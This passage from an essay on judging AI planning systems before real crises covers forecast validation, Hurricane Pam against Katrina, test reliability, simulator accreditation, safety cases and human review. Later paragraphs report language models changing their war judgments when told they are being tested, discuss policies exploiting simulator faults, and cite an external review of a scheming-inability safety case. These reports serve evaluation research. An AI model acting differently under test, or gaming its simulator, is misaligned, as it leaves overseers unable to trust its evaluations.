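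The two assessments are compatible. The Index compared countries and rated none fully prepared, so the UK could rank second and still be unready. But a reward built from the Index would have given high marks to a system that had fallen short in Cygnus.

COVID-19 confirmed the general warning from Exercise Cygnus. This is weak evidence that the exercise modeled a pandemic well, because a severe pandemic would probably strain any country. Cygnus also rehearsed an influenza pandemic, and Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports criticism that the government relied on its influenza plan early in its response to COVID-19, which the former chief medical officer Sally Davies said she regretted. An exercise that shows how badly officials would carry out a plan may not show that the plan is for the wrong disease.

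The pandemic was not a fair test of the exercise's recommendations either, because a crisis can't show whether a recommendation works if nobody acted on it. The MJ reports evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government kept the exercise's lessons secret from local government.

Hindsight also affects which exercises people remember. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) includes a timeline of key exercises between 2003 and 2018. To judge how well exercises predict crises, researchers would have to count all of them, including those for crises that never happened.

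### Hurricane Pam, part by part

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent eight days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary, slow Category 3 storm that put New Orleans under 10 to 20 feet of water. The exercise's predictions were precise enough to check one by one, and Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Beriwal (2006) compared the two storms in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, her evidence to the US Senate. Her company, IEM, had produced the projections for Pam.

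| | Projected for Pam | Katrina, as known in January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris in Louisiana | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

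The model predicted far too many deaths. The revised death toll for all of Hurricane Katrina is 1,392, according to WGNO's *Hurricane Katrina death toll lower, damage estimate higher, new federal report says*. A designer who had checked only the rain, the shelters and the power cuts would have concluded that the model was excellent.

The evacuation rate explains only part of the error. Pam's projections imply that about 5% of the 1.2 million people who stayed would die. If 80% to 90% of the region's 1.9 million people had left and 5% of the rest had died, the toll would still have been between 9,600 and 19,000. The projected death rate among those who stayed must also have been many times higher than Katrina's. Pam's slower speed may explain some of that gap, because slow storms push more water ashore.

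A component test could have revealed the evacuation error earlier, for example by comparing the 36% with evacuation rates in previous hurricanes. But people may respond differently to a stronger warning, so a rate measured in one storm may not hold in the next. Component tests work best for physical quantities such as how much water a sandbag wall holds back.

A projection can also prove wrong because people believed it. Beriwal credits the high evacuation rate mostly to accurate weather forecasts and news coverage, but argues that officials also acted in response to Pam's projected deaths, which would mean the projection helped prevent some of them. This argument is open to some doubt, because IEM had an interest in the exercise's reputation and, according to *Hurricane Pam*, planners had left evacuation before landfall out of the exercise to save money. Nobody can observe how many people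 would have left without the exercise.

Accounts of how much of the plan officials used also differ. Beriwal cites a federal official's guess that they used almost 75% of it to some degree, while CBS News reported that it was never put into effect. The Senate's account falls between these. Rescuers followed the plan's idea of taking people first to nearby high ground and then to medical centres. The exercise had also called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged them. Rescuers therefore left many people on dry ground for days without food or water. That failure supports the planners' warning about transport but doesn't show whether 600 buses would have been enough. One federal official at the workshop had estimated that the evacuation would need 5,000 buses a day.

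### Writing the forecast down first

The comparison between Pam and Katrina also depends on which version of the forecast one uses. *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004), a news release from the US disaster agency FEMA, described more than a million people evacuated and 500,000 to 600,000 buildings destroyed. Beriwal's later table lists 36% of 1.9 million people evacuated, or about 680,000, and 233,986 buildings collapsed, close to the 250,000 homes that Katrina destroyed. The definitions may differ, since "evacuated" could include people who left after the storm and a building can be beyond repair without collapsing. But the projection looks much more accurate with the later building figure than with the earlier one.

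Sources also differ on the predicted death toll. The Senate's account gives Pam's prediction as 67,000. A federal work plan from 2001 had suggested 5,000 deaths within the city, which was much closer to the actual toll.

Designers can prevent such arguments by publishing forecasts before the event. Each forecast should state the quantity, its exact definition, the data source, the date of the check and a range with a probability. For example, a system might predict with 80% confidence that between 60% and 75% of residents will leave within 36 hours of an evacuation order, as measured by traffic counters. The designers should also record what a simple rule predicts, because a system that does no better than the rule has shown little skill.

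The archive that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended would be a good place for such records. Civil Service World reports that the inquiry wants governments to publish each exercise's findings within three months and an action plan within six, and to keep them all in one place online.

Even accurate forecasts of intermediate quantities do not guarantee good decisions. Two days before Katrina's landfall, FEMA's slides cited the Hurricane Pam exercise's figures of 60,000 deaths and more than a million people displaced, and FEMA predicted that the real storm would exceed them. Katrina displaced about a million people, close to the forecast, but the predicted death toll was more than 40 times too high. A policy that weighed lives against the cost of evacuation would have depended mainly on the inaccurate death estimate.

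Advance forecasts also don't test the comparison between options. Only the forecast for the option officials choose can be checked against what happens, as with McAndrew and Reich's two forecasts for Texas.

Their main practical advantage is that some results come in while there is still time to act. In the earlier distancing example, surveys and phone records could show within a week that compliance was near 60% rather than 90%. Officials could then close venues instead, weeks before the difference appeared in the death count.

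## Judging whether a system is fit for use before the first real event

Suppose a coastal county is considering a system that plans hurricane evacuations. The system trained in simulated storms, with a reward based on emergency managers' grades. In a final test, five managers give its plans for 40 new simulated storms an average grade of 82 out of 100. No major hurricane has struck the county in living memory, so officials must decide whether that grade is enough to justify using the system.

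### What a grade of 82 establishes

Specialists in testing distinguish several properties of a score, and a score can have some of them without the others:

| Property | What the county needs to know | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the 40 storms cover the job? | None of them strikes at night or cuts off the phone network |
| Reliability | Would the same plans get the same grades again? | A plan gets 82 in March and 65 in May |
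| Construct validity | Do the grades track the quality of the plans? | Longer plans get higher grades for the same evacuation |
| Predictive validity | Do plans with higher grades work better in real storms? | In ordinary storms, they get people out no faster |

Close agreement among the five managers is evidence of reliability. If they also agree that the storms cover the job, that partly supports content validity, though all five could overlook a problem that none of them has met. Agreement doesn't establish construct validity, because all five may like long plans. It can't establish predictive validity either, because that requires results from real evacuations.

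Disagreement, on the other hand, does limit validity. If the errors in the grades are random, then

correlation between grades and true quality ≤ √reliability

Suppose one manager's grades have a reliability of 0.25, which is within the range found for the three psychiatrists who rated AI responses. Their correlation with true quality can then be at most 0.5. Averaging the grades of five such managers raises the reliability to 5 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.625, and the maximum correlation to 0.79. The real correlation may be much lower. If all five managers wrongly believe that the fastest evacuation is always the safest, their grades could be almost perfectly reliable but have no correlation with lives saved.

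### Tests that need no real event

The county can still look for faults before a hurricane arrives. It should write down beforehand which results would count against the system, because officials who have already paid for it may find reasons to excuse a bad result.

In one test, outside planners compare the system's plans with plans by the county's staff, without knowing which is which. These planners should not have helped build the reward, because training has already fitted the system to the preferences of the people who did. The plans also need a common format and length, so that the planners can't recognise the system's style or favour it for writing more. If they prefer the system's plan in 30 of 50 storms, the 95% confidence interval for how often they prefer it is 45% to 74%, so the system may be no better than the staff. A clear preference for the staff's plans would count against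 the system, as would much lower grades from the outside planners than from the original panel, since the system may have learned that panel's tastes.

Testers can get a little ground truth by planting flaws in sound plans. They move a shelter into the flood zone or assign the same buses to two towns, then check whether the grade falls. If the grade barely changes, the grades are a poor basis for a reward. MA-Bench's rubrics would probably do badly on this test, since a critical mistake hardly lowers a typical brief's score. Testers can also ask the system to find the flaws, mixing in sound plans to measure false alarms. A system that finds 20 out of 20 planted flaws could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence, and the test can't cover flaws that nobody has thought of.

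The county can also run the policy in a second simulator, built by a different team and not used in training. Some loss of performance is normal, but it is more serious if the policy now loses to a simple rule that it beat in the training simulator, such as evacuating when the forecast surge passes two metres. The policy's earlier advantage then probably depends on an assumption built into only the training simulator. A good result in the second simulator is less informative if both teams made the same assumptions.

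Testers can check whether a policy wins by exploiting faults in a simulator. *TextCraft* (2026) describes such an audit of language models playing a strategy game. Two leading models reviewed the 270 games of the three top-ranked players, and scripts compared the orders and attacks in all 900 tournament games with the recorded state of play. The audit found no exploits in the 270 games, and none of the top players' 19,925 attack orders had a target they couldn't see. However, the players couldn't read the game's code and remembered nothing between games. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is more likely to find exploits, because training reinforces whatever worked in earlier games. Such an audit also shows only that a policy obeys the simulator's rules, which may be unrealistic.

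Another test is to vary the assumptions and check that the system's advice changes when something important changes, and not otherwise. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, nine models made a single decision at round ten of a fictional crisis, and changing only the language of the prompt altered some models' advice. League and Dawson describe the opposite fault in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game. An evacuation system would have this fault if it kept sending people over a bridge that the tester had closed.

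Random tests seldom find rare failures. If a policy fails in one scenario in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 random scenarios will include no failures. A tester can have a second program search for the combination of storm, road closures and compliance in which the policy does worst compared with a simple plan. Finding even one plausible disaster counts against the policy. The search can't estimate how often the policy would fail, because it doesn't choose scenarios by how likely they are. Finding no disaster doesn't show that the policy is safe either, since the search may have been poor.

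Testers can count some failures without asking for an expert's opinion. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counted the strikes on civilian targets that language models chose in simulated conflicts. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. Both models are out of date, but a government could set a limit on such strikes and use the same method to test whether newer models meet it.

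All these tests assume that the system behaves as it would in a crisis, which may not be true of a language model. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gave 20 models identical facts about a war, with and without a statement that this was an alignment test. The statement changed the models' judgments, and for nine of them the number of civilian victims replaced the chance of success as the most important factor. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluators must allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. The county should therefore run some scenarios with signs of testing and some without, and count any systematic difference against the system. A simple policy that receives only case counts and hospital numbers, like the one in the simulated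 town, cannot detect a test.

### Accrediting a simulator for one use

Armed forces often rely on simulators for situations they can't stage, so they have formal rules for deciding when to trust one. The US Department of Defense's instruction on simulations (DoD, 2024) separates three steps. Verification checks that the program matches its developer's description. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that purpose. PandemicSimulator could pass verification because its code correctly makes simulated residents obey the rules 99% of the time, but fail validation because real residents don't comply at that rate.

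The US Department of Defense accredits a simulator only for a "specific intended use". The record must identify the use, the version, the data, the assumptions, the limitations and who made the decision. If officials accredited a traffic simulator for estimating how long an evacuation takes, they would have to assess it again before using it to train a policy that decides when to evacuate. For some subjects, a specialist body makes the final decision on validation. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, decides whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately enough, which would matter for any policy trained against a simulated enemy.

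DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) adds rules for simulations that replace live tests of military equipment. Officials must set the acceptance criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty they will tolerate. They may not validate a simulator with the data used to create, fit or train it. Under that rule, the timing of Sweden's deaths could not be used to validate PandemicSimulator.

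For conditions with no live data, DoD suggests varying the assumptions, comparing the simulator with more detailed ones, asking experts to review it, or validating its parts and the connections between them. It also warns that missing data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. Hall and Turner's *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* describes a more permissive approach at a US Navy office. The office assesses whether a simulator is credible enough for its use regardless of what validation data exist, and concentrates on the checks that would most reduce the risk of that use. That approach can work for a training exercise, where instructors can correct a mistake afterwards, but it is harder to defend for a policy that might trigger a real evacuation.

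The county could borrow these rules. It might test a flood model against tide records that the designers had not used to fit it, then accredit the model for predicting water depth on roads but not for predicting how residents would behave in a storm larger than any on record. It could treat exercises the same way, by stating beforehand what each one tests.

Accrediting the simulator does not accredit a policy trained in it, because training can exploit errors that the accreditation missed.

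### The demand for a safety case

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. In a safety case for the evacuation system, its developers might claim that it will never send people down a flooded road, and cite the flood model's accreditation, an automatic check on every route and the results of a search for failures. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that the method is difficult to apply to AI because traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known ways of failing, and modern AI systems often have none of these.

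Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no wargame involving language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. The paper concerns open-ended games, in which the models' words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. It names five failure modes. The examples here are invented:

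| Failure mode | What it might look like in a border crisis |
|---|---|
| Decision laundering | Officials who already want a blockade present a game as independent support for it |
| Adjudication opacity | The AI referee rules that an ally withdraws, and nobody can find out why |
| Role collapse | The model playing the enemy begins to reason like an adviser to the other side |
| Escalation through adjudication | Both players choose limited moves, but the referee's rulings turn them into a wider war |
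| Failure of strategic imagination | A hundred games never include the move that the real enemy makes |

Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended games today is to stress-test AI systems that could influence decisions. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game run mainly to evaluate an AI, which played Russia against people playing NATO in a simulated Arctic conflict.

Matlin rightly argues that such games can expose failures but cannot serve as safety cases. If a system recommends a nuclear strike for a trivial reason in one game, that one game disproves the claim that it never would. If it behaves well in 1,000 games, the result applies only to those scenarios and referees, which are not a random sample of future crises. This objection does not depend on a low opinion of AI's abilities. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 100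 studies, says that AI systems are rapidly approaching expert ability in strategic planning and will one day surpass it.

It is less clear what evidence could satisfy the demand. Matlin also rejects ordinary benchmarks as proof of safety. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of risk. The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the developer's evidence did not justify deployment. One was that testing a model's behaviour on specific tasks cannot alone provide enough assurance for a very high-stakes decision.

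For a broad claim, such as that a system gives safe advice in nuclear crises, the demand may therefore amount to a ban, at least for now. Designers can support narrower claims. For example, a program can check every route against a flood map, and an auditor can check the program. Even if a safety case fails, designers have to state which claims rest only on expert opinion when they write it, and outsiders can challenge those claims in a counter-case.

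### Comparing the system with human planners

The best reply to Matlin is that human plans for such events haven't passed these tests either. No general has fought a nuclear war, and the buses in the Hurricane Pam plan never arrived. CDR Salamander (2026), in *The Use and Abuse of War Games*, quotes Charles Gehrke's argument that people have treated wargames as forecasts, or even as proof, for more than a century, though they suit neither purpose. A government that rejects a system because it hasn't been validated will rely on a human plan with the same defect. League and Dawson argue that researchers should judge AI players against human play, not against perfection.

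Researchers can make that comparison, at least in games. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 107 national-security experts and several language models through the same wargame. But a difference between the two groups does not show which group was right. If the models are more aggressive, they could be wrong, or they could have judged the crisis better than the experts. A comparison is more informative when both groups can be checked against a standard that neither controls, such as planted flaws, travel times or the number of available buses.

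A system that revises an evacuation plan within minutes of a new forecast has an advantage over a staff that needs a day. But if it issues a new plan every half hour and a thorough check takes two hours, one reviewer can check only a quarter of its plans. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), the wargame designer James Moorhouse warns that AI produces far more material, all of which sounds right whether it is or not, so people who know the subject have more to check. A fair test would therefore compare the staff's usual plan with what the staff and the system produce together in the time available.

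Scale and shared errors weaken the reply more. Suppose 20 counties each need a plan, and a certain flaw would leave hospital patients behind. Each county's staff has a 10% chance of making this mistake, independently of the others. One system serving all 20 counties has only a 5% chance, but if it makes the mistake, it makes it everywhere:

| | 20 separate staffs | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
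| Average number of counties with the flaw | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that at least ten counties have it | About 7 in a million | 5% |

On average the system is twice as good, yet a failure across half the counties is thousands of times as likely. Such a failure is also worse than the same number of counties failing separately, because no neighbouring county has a working plan or spare ambulances. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a related argument about armies in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. If everyone relies on the same models, commands lose the variety of thinking that would help them notice what those models miss.

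Human planners aren't independent either. They attend the same courses and follow the same doctrine, and the UK entered the COVID-19 pandemic with a plan for influenza. If there were a 5% chance that shared doctrine misled all 20 staffs, they would be as exposed to a widespread failure as the counties using the system. How much force the reply loses therefore depends on how much human plans vary. Researchers could measure this by giving several staffs and several AI systems the same scenario, with a flaw planted in the briefing, and counting how many in each group miss it.

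The comparative test is still the right one, but it has to cover the worst plausible result as well as the average. A system that performs better on average can be suitable for advising one county but unsuitable as the only planner for an entire coast.

### Matching the role to the evidence

A system needs less evidence for a role in which people can easily check its work:

| Role | Evidence to require | Result that should rule it out |
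|---|---|---|
| Suggesting options | Outside planners find useful options among its suggestions | Planners spend more time removing bad options than they save |
| Criticising human plans | It finds planted flaws with few false alarms | Staff who use it miss more flaws than staff who don't |
| Recommending a choice | It does well in blind comparisons, a second simulator and smaller real events | Its lead disappears when a doubtful assumption changes |
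| Acting | All of the above, real results at a similar scale and a reliable way to stop it | There are no real results for that kind of action |

Criticism is a promising first role for the system because staff can often check it immediately. If the system warns that a shelter is in the flood zone, someone can look at the map. Existing results also favour this role over recommending decisions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test based on military doctrine, found models more reliable at identifying facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values under uncertainty. The main danger is that staff stop looking for flaws themselves and treat a lack of warnings as approval.

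Having a person make the final decision on a system's recommendations may provide less protection than it seems to. Suppose 5% of the recommendations are bad. Officials who think for themselves might reject 80% of those, so that bad recommendations that take effect are 1% of the total, while officials who usually defer to the system might reject only 20%, leaving 4%, close to the 5% that would take effect with no one checking. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, makes this argument about military targeting, where often the only difference between an advisory system and an autonomous weapon is a person who is prone to defer. Testers should therefore evaluate the officials and the system together, by slipping bad recommendations into an exercise and counting how many the officials accept.

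Evidence for one version of a system may not apply to another. *WARBENCH* (2026), which tested models on 136 military scenarios, concluded that the leading models of early 2026 were not ready to make tactical decisions without supervision. It also found catastrophic failures when models were heavily compressed to fit on limited hardware. A county that tested the full system and then installed a compressed copy on laptops would have to test the copy too.

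For some decisions, governments have already ruled out the last role. Horowitz (2026) notes that France, China, the UK and the US have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that a US defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

A hurricane response system could still take limited actions, such as moving buses into position or opening a shelter, because officials can reverse those steps and ordinary storms regularly test them. An order to evacuate a whole city is hard to reverse, and ordinary storms rarely test one, so that decision should stay with an official. If the storm might cut off communications, officials can approve a fallback plan in advance for the system to carry out when it can't reach them.
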